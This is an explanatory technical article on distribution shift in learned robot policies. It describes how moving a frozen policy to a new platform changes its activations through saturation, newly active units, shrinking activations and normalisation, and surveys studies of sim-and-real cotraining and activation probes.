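# Distribution shift in learned robot policies: what a network's activations show when it runs on an unfamiliar platform

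## Robot policies, platforms and activations

A robot policy is a neural network that turns sensor readings into movement commands. Engineers train it on one platform and often run it on another. The platform is everything the policy acts through: the robot's body, motors, cameras and other sensors, and control timing, whether simulated or physical. Engineers typically move a policy from a simulator, where falls and collisions do no damage, to a real machine. A policy is frozen if nobody changes the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) after training. For example, a flight controller copied unaltered from a simulator to a drone's onboard computer is a frozen policy.

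A frozen policy computes the same function wherever it runs, but a new platform changes the sensor readings it receives and the movements its commands produce. Engineers call the resulting difference between the training data and the data encountered in use a distribution shift.

Part of that shift can show up inside the network. Each unit produces a number, called its activation, for every input. Researchers can compare activations recorded on the new platform with those from the old one to try to learn whether the policy will still work, ideally before the robot drops or hits something.

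### One control step

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of transfer from simulation to physical robots, describes the control loop using a policy and two models. At time t, the robot and its surroundings are in a state s_t, which includes properties that no sensor measures, such as the friction of a table top. An observation model O maps the state to an observation z_t. The policy maps that observation, or a summary of recent ones, to an action a_t. A transition model T then determines the next state s_{t+1} from s_t and a_t, and the loop repeats. Both O and T depend on the platform.

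*RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025) describes a small policy trained to fly quadrotors, which are drones with four propellers. At each step, the policy receives 22 numbers: position, orientation (as a three-by-three matrix), linear velocity, angular velocity and the four motor commands from the previous step. It returns four new motor commands.

Many policies first normalise each input by subtracting its average in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. If a joint's velocity averaged 0 in training with a standard deviation of 0.5 radians per second, a reading of 2 enters the network as 4. *DiffClone* (2024), a method for learning robot policies from demonstrations, uses this step to make the trained policy more stable. The average and standard deviation stay fixed along with the weights, so a faster motor or a sensor with a constant offset can feed the network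 values far from any it received in training.

The numbers then pass through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to get its activation. With inputs 4 and 1, weights 0.5 and −1, and a constant of 0.2, the sum is 1.2. If the function replaces negative sums with zero, the activation is also 1.2. If the first input were 0.5 instead, the sum would be −0.55 and the activation 0. The activations of a layer form a vector, which is the input to the next layer. An unusual reading can push some units to the limit of their range or activate units that were inactive in training.

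The last layer outputs the action, which the hardware then carries out. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that policies seldom set motor torque directly. One or more low-level controllers convert a target position or velocity into a motor signal, often through filters and safety limits that the vendor does not let users inspect. The robot moves, and its sensors take new readings for the next step.

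### Three kinds of policy

The *RAPTOR* drone policy described above is small and recurrent. It has 2,084 parameters and a hidden layer of 16 units, and it needs less than 10% of the available computing power on even the most constrained drones that Eschmann and colleagues flew. Unlike a feed-forward policy, whose action depends only on the present observation, a recurrent policy carries a vector from one step to the next, so its activations reflect the flight so far as well as the latest reading.

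A diffusion policy produces actions by removing noise. In the version of Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, the computation starts from a random sequence of actions, A^K, and repeats the update

A^{k−1} = α(A^k − γ ε(O, A^k, k) + noise)

until k reaches 0. Here O stands for the latest observations, ε is the network's estimate of the noise still present, and α and γ set the size of each correction. To train the network, one takes a demonstrated action sequence, adds a known amount of noise and penalises the squared error of the estimate. On physical robots Chi and colleagues used 100 noise levels in training and 10 in operation, which took a tenth of a second on a graphics card. The part of the network that processes camera images runs once per decision and the noise estimator runs ten times. So an activation in the estimator belongs to a particular denoising step, and it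 also depends on the random starting sequence. Two recordings of the same scene on the same robot will differ somewhat for that reason alone.

Some robot policies predict a sequence of actions, called a chunk, and the robot carries out the first part of it before the policy computes again. Carrying out eight actions at a time worked best on most of the tasks Chi and colleagues tried. On a real arm pushing a T-shaped block, their policy issued 10 commands a second, which were interpolated to 125 a second for the motors. At 10 commands a second, eight actions last 0.8 seconds, during which the policy receives no new observations and produces no new activations.

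A vision-language-action model (VLA) is much larger. Its developers take a model pretrained on images and text and train it to output robot actions from camera images and an instruction such as "lift the cup". OpenVLA and π0 are well-known examples. The kinds of policy also overlap, since some VLAs generate their actions by a procedure closely related to denoising. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026), a survey that includes both OpenVLA and π0, stresses how much work remains when such a model moves to a new body. The same command, such as "move the hand five centimetres forward", can produce different physical results on two robots that both accept it.

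### What can differ between platforms

*Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot training data, divides the mismatches between simulated and real robots into visual, kinematic and dynamic ones. Kinematic mismatches are differences in body shape, joint limits, coordinate frames and controller rate, and careful modelling can often reduce them. Dynamic mismatches are harder to remove because simulators only partly capture contact, friction and the flexing of parts. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of grasping with a robot hand, lists several that come from the motors alone: play in the gears, friction that holds a joint still until the force is large enough, loss of torque at speed, and delayed response.

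The symptoms help distinguish the causes. According to *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026), wrong dynamics typically produce overshoot, sluggish movement or unexpected slipping, whereas wrong observations lead the robot to carry out a sound plan at the wrong place or time.

| What differs | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Simple simulators omit the lens flare and rolling-shutter distortion of a real camera | Aljalbout and colleagues |
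| Camera pose | A camera tilted by a few degrees shifts the apparent position of a cup, and the arm reaches beside it | Constructed example |
| Body geometry | A hand with a different number of fingers needs a different grasp to lift the same cup | Domae and colleagues |
| Mass and friction | Water bottles bring a drone's take-off weight up to 2.4 kg | Eschmann and colleagues |
| Motor response | A sagging battery voltage lowers the greatest torque a joint can deliver | Aljalbout and colleagues |
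| Sensor noise | A real depth camera loses data at the edges of objects, where many simulators add only uniform random noise | Aljalbout and colleagues |
| Delay | Velocity readings that arrive 10 to 30 milliseconds late make a drone bob up and down | Eschmann and colleagues |
| Control rate | Low-level control runs at one frequency in simulation and at another on the robot, and the motion becomes unstable | Aljalbout and colleagues |

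How large a difference between platforms looks may not predict how much it harms a policy. The *RAPTOR* policy flew ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms, with different motors, frames and propellers, and remained stable on all of them. Eschmann and colleagues concluded that wrong values for the drone's physical parameters mattered less than delays and other artefacts of the onboard software. This is partly because they trained the policy on 1,000 simulated quadrotors with widely varying mass and motors. They propose adding the delays found in deployment to future training.

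### Changed inputs and changed answers

Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, use a delivery drone to distinguish two ways a platform or its surroundings can differ from training. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the right output for any given input stays the same, as when engineers train the drone's vision model on daytime pictures and then fly the drone at night. Under concept shift, the right output for a given input changes. For example, as the drone's motors wear out, a learned model of its response to commands becomes dangerously inaccurate.

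The correct action for a robot policy can change before its inputs do. Suppose someone hooks a full water bottle onto a hovering drone. At that instant, the drone's position, orientation and velocity are the same as without the bottle, but it needs more thrust to stay up. A frozen feed-forward policy that receives the same inputs computes the same activations and issues the same command, which is now too weak. The inputs differ only once the drone starts to sink.

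The best action depends on the state and on parameters such as mass and motor delay, which the drone cannot measure directly. Eschmann and colleagues derive from this that a policy should use all past observations and actions. For example, if a command that used to hold the drone level now lets it drop, that change is evidence of a heavier load. However, *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that most policies trained by imitation receive only the last one or two frames. Missing context can also spoil training data. In an example from *Physical AI*, an action that was correct for a heavy payload becomes a wrong label once the dataset no longer records the payload.

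A single fault, whether in the camera or the arm, often changes both the policy's inputs and the correct action for a given input. A camera that has slipped on its mount changes the pictures, and it also changes the correct reach for any given picture, since a cup in the middle of the image is now in a different place relative to the robot. A heavier arm changes the correct torque and, a moment later, the joint readings.

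### Why errors accumulate

A robot policy's actions affect its next input, whereas an image classifier's mistake on one photograph does not change the next photograph. A small error can move the arm to a position the demonstrations never covered, where the policy's next action tends to be worse. Roboticists call this compounding errors.

*Physical AI* restates a bound that Ross and Bagnell published in 2010 for policies trained by imitation. If the policy errs with probability ε at each step on states the expert would visit, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1, the excess cost over T steps can reach the order of T²ε. The bound grows with the square of T because a first error may occur at any step t, with probability at most ε, and in the worst case all the T − t steps after it go wrong too. Summing ε(T − t) over all steps gives about εT²/2. With ε at 0.001, this worst case gives about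 5 bad steps in a rollout (one attempt at the task) of 100 steps, and about 45 in a rollout of 300.

The cost of mistakes grows more slowly with task length when they are easy to repair and the training data contain the repairs. In Dataset Aggregation (DAgger), an expert labels the states that the learner reaches in its own attempts. The learner's cost exceeds the expert's by at most uTε plus a constant, where T is the number of steps in the task, ε is the learner's error on those states, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of finishing the task if the expert takes over. For example, u is small if a mistake can only move a gripper a centimetre off course, and large if it can make the robot drop an egg.

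Neither bound covers a change of platform. Both assume that the robot responds to commands as it did in training, and ε in the first describes performance on familiar states. On a new platform, the first observation may already be unfamiliar, and a command that was right in training may take the robot into an unfamiliar state.

How much compounding errors matter in practice is less settled than the theory suggests. Many roboticists justify executing long chunks of actions by arguing that fewer decisions give errors fewer chances to build up. Zeng and colleagues tested this on a simulated furniture-assembly task, using a variant of DAgger to reduce compounding errors. This changed the best chunk length somewhat, but far less than replacing a demonstrator whose actions depended on the past with one whose actions depended only on the present. The experiment didn't involve a change of platform,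 so it provides little evidence about how errors grow after a transfer.

### Out-of-distribution, probes and AUROC

An observation or activation is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlikely under the training data, as judged by a stated measure. The measure has to be stated because Sinha and colleagues found no generally accepted precise definition of OOD. Suppose a unit's activation averaged 0.4 in training, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A detector based on distance from the average would flag a value of 0.9, which is five standard deviations away. But if a unit's activation was always close to either 0.1 or 0.9, equally often, the same detector would pass a value of 0.5 because it equals the average, even though nothing like it occurred in training. Such averages are calculated from the reference set, which is the activations recorded under known conditions.

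A probe is a small model that researchers train on a network's activations to predict some fact about the situation. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results plus a constant. Eschmann and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict a quadrotor's thrust-to-weight ratio, its maximum thrust divided by its weight, from the policy's 16 hidden activations. They collected 100 new simulated flights for each of 1,000 quadrotors and set aside a fifth of the data for testing. The probe accounted for about 95% of the variation in the ratio (R² = 0.949), although nobody had trained the policy to estimate it. This result shows that the activations contain the information, but a probe alone cannot show whether the policy uses it.

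Two other probes matter for transfer. A domain probe is a small classifier that predicts which platform or environment the activations came from. A failure probe predicts whether the rollout will fail.

AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose a failure probe gives scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three rollouts that failed, and 0.5 and 0.2 to two that succeeded. The failed rollout scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one failure and one success, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 0.3 to every score would not change it, even though many more rollouts might then cross a fixed alarm threshold.

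### The practical question

If a policy has worked on platform A and engineers have recorded its activations on platform B, what can they conclude about its behaviour on B?

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap from the performance gap. The reality gap is the difference between two environments in sensor readings and in how the robot responds. The performance gap is the difference between the results one policy obtains in them, |J_A − J_B|, where J is the expected total reward. Engineers care about the performance gap, but activations bear more directly on the reality gap, and only on the part of it that has reached the policy's inputs. A policy can succeed despite a considerable reality gap if it is robust to the differences.

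Eschmann and colleagues moved their frozen drone policy to a second simulator, whose quadrotor had a thrust-to-weight ratio of about 12. No quadrotor in training had exceeded 5. The new platform was far out of distribution by that measure, but the policy still kept the drone stable and followed agile paths, with a substantial error in height. A detector that only flagged the platform as unfamiliar would have been correct, but the engineers could not have used it to predict whether the drone would crash, fly badly or fly well. They could have found out from trial flights, at some risk to a real drone. In the water bottle case, by contrast, the activations at first look entirely familiar even though the command is already wrong.

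## How a change of platform reaches the activations

A new platform can change a frozen policy's activations only by changing the policy's inputs. In the first layer, each unit's sum changes by the weighted total of the input changes, and any resulting change in the unit's activation passes to the next layer.

A large shift in a policy's inputs does not always change a unit's activation much. For example, a wheeled robot's policy might have a unit with a weight of 0.8 on the left wheel's speed and −0.8 on the right wheel's. If new motors make both wheels 1 m/s faster, the two changes cancel and the activation stays the same. If only the left wheel gets faster by that amount, the unit's weighted sum of inputs rises by 0.8.

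The effect of a changed sum depends on the nonlinear function applied to it. Two such functions are common in robot policies. Tanh squeezes every sum into the range from −1 to 1. ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

### Saturation

An example is a tanh unit with a single input, the robot's speed, and a weight of 0.8. In training, the speed averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, so the policy divides each reading by 0.5.

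| Speed | Normalised input | Sum | Activation | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 1 | 0.8 | 0.664 | 0.559 |
| 2 m/s | 4 | 3.2 | 0.997 | 0.0066 |

The slope is the rate at which the activation changes with the sum, and it equals 1 minus the square of the activation. At 2 m/s the unit responds about 84 times less to a small change of speed than at 0.5 m/s. The activation rises by 0.258 when the robot accelerates from 0.5 to 1 m/s, but by only 0.003 when it accelerates from 2 to 2.5 m/s. Engineers call a unit saturated when its activation barely changes with its input. The activation still indicates to later layers that the robot is moving fast, but it gives them little information about how fast.

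Saturation can also arise during training, without any change of platform. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) describes a flight controller that learns while it flies. Large updates can push its weights so far that the slope of the output units falls to 0.001 or less. With an added penalty on abrupt changes in action, the slopes stayed at 0.6 or above. Engineers can therefore conclude little from a saturated unit on a new platform until they check how often the same unit saturated on the old one.

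### What saturation does to control

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Generalization in Policy Networks*, worked out how saturation affects a whole policy. They used the double integrator, a textbook control problem in which a point moves along a line. The policy receives the point's position and velocity and sets its acceleration, anywhere from −5 to 5, to bring the point to rest at position 0.

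The state (position and velocity together) is a direction d multiplied by a length l, so a first-layer unit with weights w has the activation tanh(l w·d). As l grows, this approaches 1 if w·d is positive and −1 if it is negative. Each unit therefore divides the possible states along a straight line through the origin, and far from the origin the first layer's activations encode little more than which side of each line the state is on. At that distance, all states between two neighbouring lines get almost the same command. In the trained policies, the command switched from near one limit to near the other across such a line.

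The fastest way to reach the target is to accelerate fully and then brake fully, so switching between extremes is not a fault in itself. *An Actor Critic Method for Free Terminal Time Optimal Control* (2022) uses tanh units for this problem because they can saturate smoothly at the two limits. The difficulty is timing the switch. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so the correct switching points lie on a curve, and a straight line gives the correct switching point for only one starting distance on each side of the target.

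Suppose the line is right for a start 10 metres from the target, where braking should begin at the halfway point, at 7.1 m/s. The policy then brakes whenever the speed in metres per second exceeds 1.41 times the remaining distance in metres. From a start 40 metres away, it should start braking with 20 metres left, but it starts with 11.9 metres left, at 16.8 m/s. It needs 28.1 metres to stop, so it overshoots by about 16 metres.

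Zhang, Han and colleagues saw this pattern in simulation. A policy with a steep line did well from a short distance but braked late and overshot from 20 and 40 units away. A policy with a flatter line was close to optimal from 40 units and crept towards the target from 20 and 10. They trained networks with four reinforcement-learning algorithms, which improve a policy by trial and reward. The boundary straightened with distance under all four, so they attribute the straightening to the network's structure. One failed policy had what they call dead zones, where position, velocity and commanded acceleration all had the same sign. Once the point entered a dead zone, it accelerated away from the target and never returned.

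The derivation assumes tanh units without bias terms. ReLU networks with biases also produced straight boundaries, but these were no longer predictable from the first layer's weights. The point's dynamics stayed the same, and only its distance from the target grew. The study therefore shows how large inputs affect a small policy. It did not test a new platform, though one can produce large inputs.

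### Units that switch on for the first time

A ReLU unit never saturates on the positive side, but it can be off for every input in training and then switch on. Let x be the normalised speed from the example above, and suppose the units already on give the command 0.6x. Another unit computes x − 3.5 and has an outgoing weight of −2. In training x never exceeded 3, so this unit was always off. On the new platform the robot reaches 2 m/s, which makes x equal to 4. The unit's activation is then 0.5, which lowers the command from 2.4 to 1.4. At 3 m/s the command is −1.4, which drives the motor backwards.

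The unit's activation was always zero during training, so its outgoing weight of −2 had no effect on the network's output. Training changes an outgoing weight in proportion to the unit's activation, so this weight still has the random value it started with, unless the training method also shrinks all weights a little at each step.

For x below 3.5 the command is 0.6x, and above 3.5 it is 7 − 1.4x. Each of these ranges is a linear region, a set of inputs for which the same units are on. Within a region, the network reduces to a single formula, Wx + b, where x is now the full input vector. W is the product of the layers' weight matrices, with the weights leaving any unit that is off set to zero. *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues, 2022) identifies each region by its activation pattern, a list with a 1 for every unit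 that is on and a 0 for every one that is off.

Engineers could record the patterns that occur on platform A and look for new ones on platform B, but a new pattern may be harmless because two neighbouring regions can have nearly the same formula. Counting how often the policy moves between regions would probably not help much either. Cohan and colleagues counted these crossings for simulated walking and swimming robots, then divided the count by the number of units and the length of the path. The result was in the same range along the trained policy's own path as along paths produced by random actions. The network therefore divides rarely visited states about as finely as frequently visited ones, even though training has had less chance to correct its formulas for the rarely visited states.

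Cohan and colleagues also followed random straight lines through the origin and found roughly one crossing per unit. Since the crossings are finite in number, a single formula must hold beyond the last one. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) similarly proves that, in ReLU networks with far more weights than they need to fit the data, predictions converge to linear functions along any direction from the origin. A ReLU policy with no limit on its output can therefore produce ever larger commands as its inputs grow, whereas a tanh policy's commands level off.

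### Activations that shrink

Unfamiliar inputs can also make activations smaller. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied this in image and text models. They rotated pictures of handwritten digits and added noise to photographs, then measured the length of the activation vector after multiplication by the next layer's weights. This length fell in the later layers as the distortion increased. A larger network trained on ordinary photographs showed the same trend when they gave it sketches and artistic renditions.

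Their explanation is that training activations mostly lie along a few directions, and the next layer's weights respond strongly to those directions. Unfamiliar inputs produce activations that point partly in other directions. For example, suppose a unit has weights of 1 and −1. A familiar pair of activations, (4, 0), gives a weighted sum of 4, while an unfamiliar pair of the same length, (2.83, 2.83), gives 0. The unit then adds a constant that is the same for every input, and for the unfamiliar pair this constant is the whole result. After several such layers, the output depends mainly on the constants rather than the input.

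This fixed output tended to be close to what Kang and colleagues call the optimal constant solution, the best single output a network could give if it had to ignore its input. For a network trained to minimise squared error, that is the average of the training targets. Across eight datasets, the outputs generally moved closer to this constant as the data became less familiar.

Whether such a default is safe depends on how engineers train the network. Kang and colleagues trained an image model to predict the reward for each possible answer: 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Naming any given class earned −3.5 on average, less than abstaining, so the model abstained more often as the images became noisier. An ordinary classifier trained on the same images almost never abstained.

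Kang and colleagues did not test robots, but if a policy trained by imitation with squared error behaved in the same way, its commands would drift towards the average demonstrated action. This might be harmless for an arm that mostly makes small movements. But if half the demonstrations steer left around a post and half steer right, the average action drives the robot into the post.

Saturation and shrinking both make a policy less responsive to its inputs. Saturated units sit near −1 or 1 and can push the command to one limit or the other, depending on the direction of the input. When activations shrink, the command moves towards one moderate value whatever the input. An alarm that responds only to unusually large activations would miss shrinking.

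Whether activations grow or shrink seems to depend on the kind of shift. Doubling every input doesn't change the direction of the input vector, so it tends to make sums larger. Changing what the camera sees can turn the vector towards directions that the weights barely respond to. On this reasoning, a faster motor would tend to enlarge activations and a new camera to shrink them, but there are exceptions even among images. Kang and colleagues trained a model to estimate people's ages from photographs. Blurring the photographs shrank the model's activations, but adding noisy pixels enlarged them and raised the estimated ages. They suspect that the model had learned to treat rough texture as wrinkles.

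### Normalisation can hide or amplify a shift

Some policies normalise the sums inside the network as well as the inputs. Clipping the normalised inputs is the simplest way to hide a shift. The robot-arm policy in *Sim and Real* (2021) clips every normalised input to between −5 and 5. If the standard deviation were 0.5 m/s, readings of 2.5 and 10 m/s would both enter such a network as 5, and every later activation would be the same for both.

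Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a layer's values from each value and divides the result by their standard deviation. The values 1, 2 and 3 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If a brighter lamp doubles them to 2, 4 and 6, the result is the same. This protects the policy if brightness is irrelevant to the task, but it discards information the policy needs if the doubled quantity was speed.

*Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses a similar problem in a method that scales each input vector to length 1. Scaling alone would turn both [1, 0] and [2, 0] into [1, 0], so the method first appends a constant to each vector. With a constant of 1, the two vectors become [0.71, 0, 0.71] and [0.89, 0, 0.45] and remain distinct. Very large inputs still end up close together. For example, [20, 0] and [40, 0] differ by less than 0.03 in each component after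 the same treatment.

Batch normalisation can amplify a shift, because in operation it uses averages and standard deviations stored from training. If a unit's sum averaged 2 in training with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a new camera raises it to 2.5, the normalised value is 5. *ReAct* (2021), a study of detecting unfamiliar images, found that stored statistics can produce abnormally high activations on unfamiliar photographs. It also found unusual activation patterns in a network that normalised its weights instead, so stored statistics cannot be the only cause.

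These high activations may be compatible with the shrinking that Kang and colleagues found, which also appeared in networks with batch or layer normalisation. *ReAct* measured the activations of individual units, while Kang and colleagues measured the length of a whole vector after the next layer's weights had acted on it. A few units could rise sharply while that length fell. Both studies used classifiers, so engineers working with a robot policy should look for changes in both directions.

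### How a recurrent policy carries a shift forward

Because a recurrent policy carries a vector from one step to the next, a single bad reading can affect its activations for several steps. Take a recurrent unit with activation

h_t = tanh(0.9 h_{t−1} + 0.5 x_t),

where x_t is the normalised reading at step t. The unit starts at 0, receives a single reading of 4 and then receives only zeros. Its activation jumps to 0.96 and then falls to 0.70, 0.56, 0.46 and 0.39. Four steps after the sensor returned to normal, the unit still has two-fifths of its peak activation. A feed-forward unit would have returned to 0 at once.

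The effect of a small permanent offset can build up in the same way. If a new sensor reads 0.4 too high at every step, the activation is only 0.20 at the first step but climbs to about 0.66 over the following steps. An engineer who inspected only the first few steps on the new platform would underestimate the shift.

### Disordered activations before a fall

The sequence of activations can also change on unfamiliar inputs. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration*, examined this in policies for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. They trained one policy by behaviour cloning, in which the network learns to copy the expert's action in each recorded state. They trained a second policy on the same data with an extra penalty. The penalty pushed the directions of change in the last hidden layer between similar states to match the pattern of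 changes in the expert's actions.

A walking robot repeats its movements, so its activations should trace a repeating path. Both policies' activations did so on the expert's recordings. The changes from one activation vector to the next fell into two groups, one for each diagonal pair of legs on the ground.

The researchers then fed both networks the states recorded from a rollout on unfamiliar states in which the behaviour-cloning policy had failed. Because both networks received the same states, any difference in the activations came from the networks. In the second network, the two groups were still visible before the failure, and the bad states near the end were separate from the rest. In the behaviour-cloning network, the steps pointed in inconsistent directions. Some of the bad states near the end were also in the same area as healthy states from earlier in the rollout, so a detector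 that compared single activation vectors with healthy ones might have missed them.

However, the plots show only two dimensions of a 128-unit layer, and states that overlap in the plots may be far apart in the other dimensions. The analysis also covers only one failed rollout, so it can't establish how often equally disordered activations precede a recovery.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also tested both methods in simulation on increasingly rough ground, after training on a single recording from flat ground. The behaviour-cloning policy deteriorated quickly and failed on ground where the policy trained with the extra penalty kept walking. Both methods had copied the expert with similarly low error during training, so that error did not predict the difference. The robot's body was the same throughout. The results link orderly activations to robustness on new terrain, but the extra penalty may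 have improved walking in some other way and made the activations more orderly as a side effect.

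## What changes between simulation and the physical robot

When engineers move a policy from a simulator to a physical robot, the images and the physics both change. The most detailed measurements of how this affects activations come from cotraining, which trains one policy on many simulated demonstrations and a few from the target domain, usually the real robot. Two studies examined the activations of cotrained policies, one during block pushing and one during tasks with nuts and mugs. These policies had already learned from both domains, so neither study tests a frozen policy's activations in a domain it has never seen. The results therefore apply only indirectly to a policy trained in simulation alone.

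### Telling simulation from reality while pushing a block

In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining Of Diffusion Policies For Planar Pushing*, Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion policies to push a T-shaped block to a marked position. Each policy receives the pusher's position and images from an overhead camera and a wrist camera, and outputs where the pusher should go next. A person steered the arm to record the real demonstrations, and a planning program generated the simulated ones.

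A policy trained on 10 real demonstrations alone succeeded in 2 of 20 real trials. Cotraining on the best mixture of real and simulated data raised that to 14. With 50 real demonstrations, cotraining raised the count from 10 to 19.

The researchers then trained domain probes on four cotrained policies, using two activations from each network. The first was the observation embedding, a vector that condenses the network's images and the pusher's position. The second was the final activation before the output.

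| Real demonstrations | Simulated demonstrations | Share of real data in training | Probe accuracy, observation embedding | Probe accuracy, final activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 75% | 100% | 74.2% |
| 50 | 2,000 | 75% | 100% | 89% |
| 10 | 500 | 75% | 100% | 84% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.5% | 100% | 93% |

Perfect accuracy at the embedding is unsurprising, because the two sets of images differ in lighting and colour. The scores at the final activation are more informative, provided the test data were balanced so that guessing would score 50%. Later layers can lose information about the domain, but they cannot recover it once it is gone. Wei and colleagues infer that the policies kept this information because it matters for choosing an action, but ordinary training does not force a network to discard information it doesn't use.

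The policies' behaviour offers some evidence that they used the domain information. For each chunk of actions, the researchers looked up the closest matches among the demonstrations. On the real robot, most matches came from real demonstrations, even though the policy had trained on 50 real and 500 simulated ones. The researchers interpret the occasional simulated matches as simulation filling gaps in the real data. But the measure of closeness included the observation embedding as well as the actions. Since that embedding identifies the domain perfectly, including it would make same-domain matches more likely whatever the policy did.

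### When a visible difference helps

In a stronger test, Wei and colleagues replaced the real robot with a second simulator, which had warmer light, shadows and more complete physics. The original simulator used a quasistatic model, which ignores momentum, so a pushed block stops as soon as the pusher does. With two simulators, the researchers could remove either the visual or the physical difference and test each policy in up to 200 trials.

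Making the images match raised the success rate when the physics were the same and lowered it when they differed. Where the physics differed, adding a label to the policy's inputs, (1, 0) for one simulator and (0, 1) for the other, restored the success rate.

Suppose the block slides on for 1 centimetre after the pusher stops in the target simulator, but not in the original one. To move the block 10 centimetres, the policy should push for 9 centimetres in the target and 10 in the original. The policy can learn both distances if the images from the two simulators look different. If they look identical, it can't tell at the start of the push which distance applies, and some of its pushes in the target will be too long. When the physics match, the right push is the same in both simulators, so a visual difference is just extra variation that the network has to learn to ignore.

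Perfectly matching the images reduced performance slightly. Matching the physics had a larger effect, and the resulting policy did 15.5% better than one trained with the usual physical mismatch. Physics may not be the only reason for a policy to distinguish the two domains, because a near-optimal planner produced one set of demonstrations and a person produced the other. A policy that confused the domains would also mix the two styles of pushing.

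### Disjoint, structured and overlapping activations

Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, distinguish two properties of a network cotrained on simulated and real data. Representation alignment is how close the activations from the two domains are for comparable situations. Domain discernibility is how well a classifier can tell from the activations which domain they came from. A network can have both, because two clouds of points that overlap in every direction but one are close together, but a classifier can still separate them along the remaining direction.

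The researchers derived what an ideal diffusion policy would do after training on a mixture. At each denoising step, its correction is a weighted average of the corrections that the two datasets call for. The weight on the target dataset is

W = w p_T / (w p_T + (1 − w) p_S).

Here w is the share of target data in training, p_T measures how well the target demonstrations match the current situation, and p_S measures the same for the simulated demonstrations. A demonstration adds to this match only if its activations are close to the current ones and adding noise to its action could plausibly produce the current noisy action.

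Suppose w is 0.1 and the robot is in the target domain. The values of p_T and p_S below are made up to illustrate the three cases.

| Case | p_T | p_S | Weight on target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint: activations from the two domains are far apart | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Structured: close together but still distinguishable | 1 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| Overlapping: indistinguishable | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

In the disjoint case, the policy uses only its target demonstrations. In the structured case, it also uses the simulated ones but gives the target ones most of the weight. When the activations overlap completely, simulated demonstrations get 90% of the weight even though the robot is in the target domain. This does no harm if the same action is correct in both domains. Otherwise, the policy will produce the simulated action on some attempts and the target action on others.

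Lei and colleagues checked this with a small network that learned to map three numbers to two, from about 30 target and 3,000 source examples. They set the distance between the domains by hand. The type of alignment accounted for around half the variation in the network's error, and the mixing ratio w for about a fifth.

The weight also changes during denoising. While the action is still very noisy, it could have come from either dataset. As the noise falls, the action comes to resemble those in one dataset, and the weight shifts to that dataset. Relatedly, a diffusion policy determines the overall path at high noise and refines short movements at low noise. *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (Wei, Pfaff and colleagues, 2026) exploits this by using less suitable demonstrations only at noise levels where they resemble the target data. This beat ordinary cotraining in tests that included a gap between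 simulation and reality. Simulated data may help a policy learn where an arm should go even if the simulator models the last few millimetres of contact poorly.

### Alignment and success on three tasks

Lei and colleagues trained larger diffusion policies to fit a nut onto a peg, hang up a mug and put a mug away. For each task they collected 50 human demonstrations in the target domain and generated about 3,000 simulated ones. They trained policies at eight ratios of target to simulated data, from no target data to only target data. They tested each checkpoint (a saved version of a policy) in 200 trials in simulation or 30 on the real robot. In some experiments the target was a second simulator that differed in its images, its physics or both.

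To measure alignment, they took 1,024 activation vectors from each domain and calculated the Wasserstein distance between the two sets, which is the smallest average distance the points in one set would have to move to match the other. Success was generally higher when the sets were closer. The correlations were mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, though in some settings one of the two correlation measures was only about 0.4.

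The exception was the setting where only the physics differed. There the correlation could become negative, so better alignment went with lower success. On two of the tasks, policies also did worse when only the physics differed than when both images and physics did, even though the domains were more similar. This fits the planar pushing result. If two domains look alike but need different actions, aligning their activations can mix up the actions.

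A correlation across mixing ratios can't show that alignment causes success, because the ratio also changes how much each dataset influences the actions. So the researchers tested this by adding a training penalty that pushed the two domains' activations apart. Average success fell from 0.52 to 0.47.

| Task | Ordinary cotraining | With separation encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly | 0.85 | 0.79 |
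| Putting the mug away | 0.44 | 0.415 |
| Hanging the mug | 0.27 | 0.215 |

The drops are modest. With 200 trials, a success rate near 0.44 has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, which is larger than the drop on the second task. Chance is a less likely explanation because all three rates fell, but the added penalty may also have disturbed training in other ways.

A two-layer classifier could still identify the domain from the same layer's activations with about 100% accuracy in every setting. The two results may differ partly because the researchers normalised each domain's activations separately before calculating the distance they used to measure alignment. If this included subtracting each domain's average, it would have removed any constant offset between the domains, which a classifier can easily detect.

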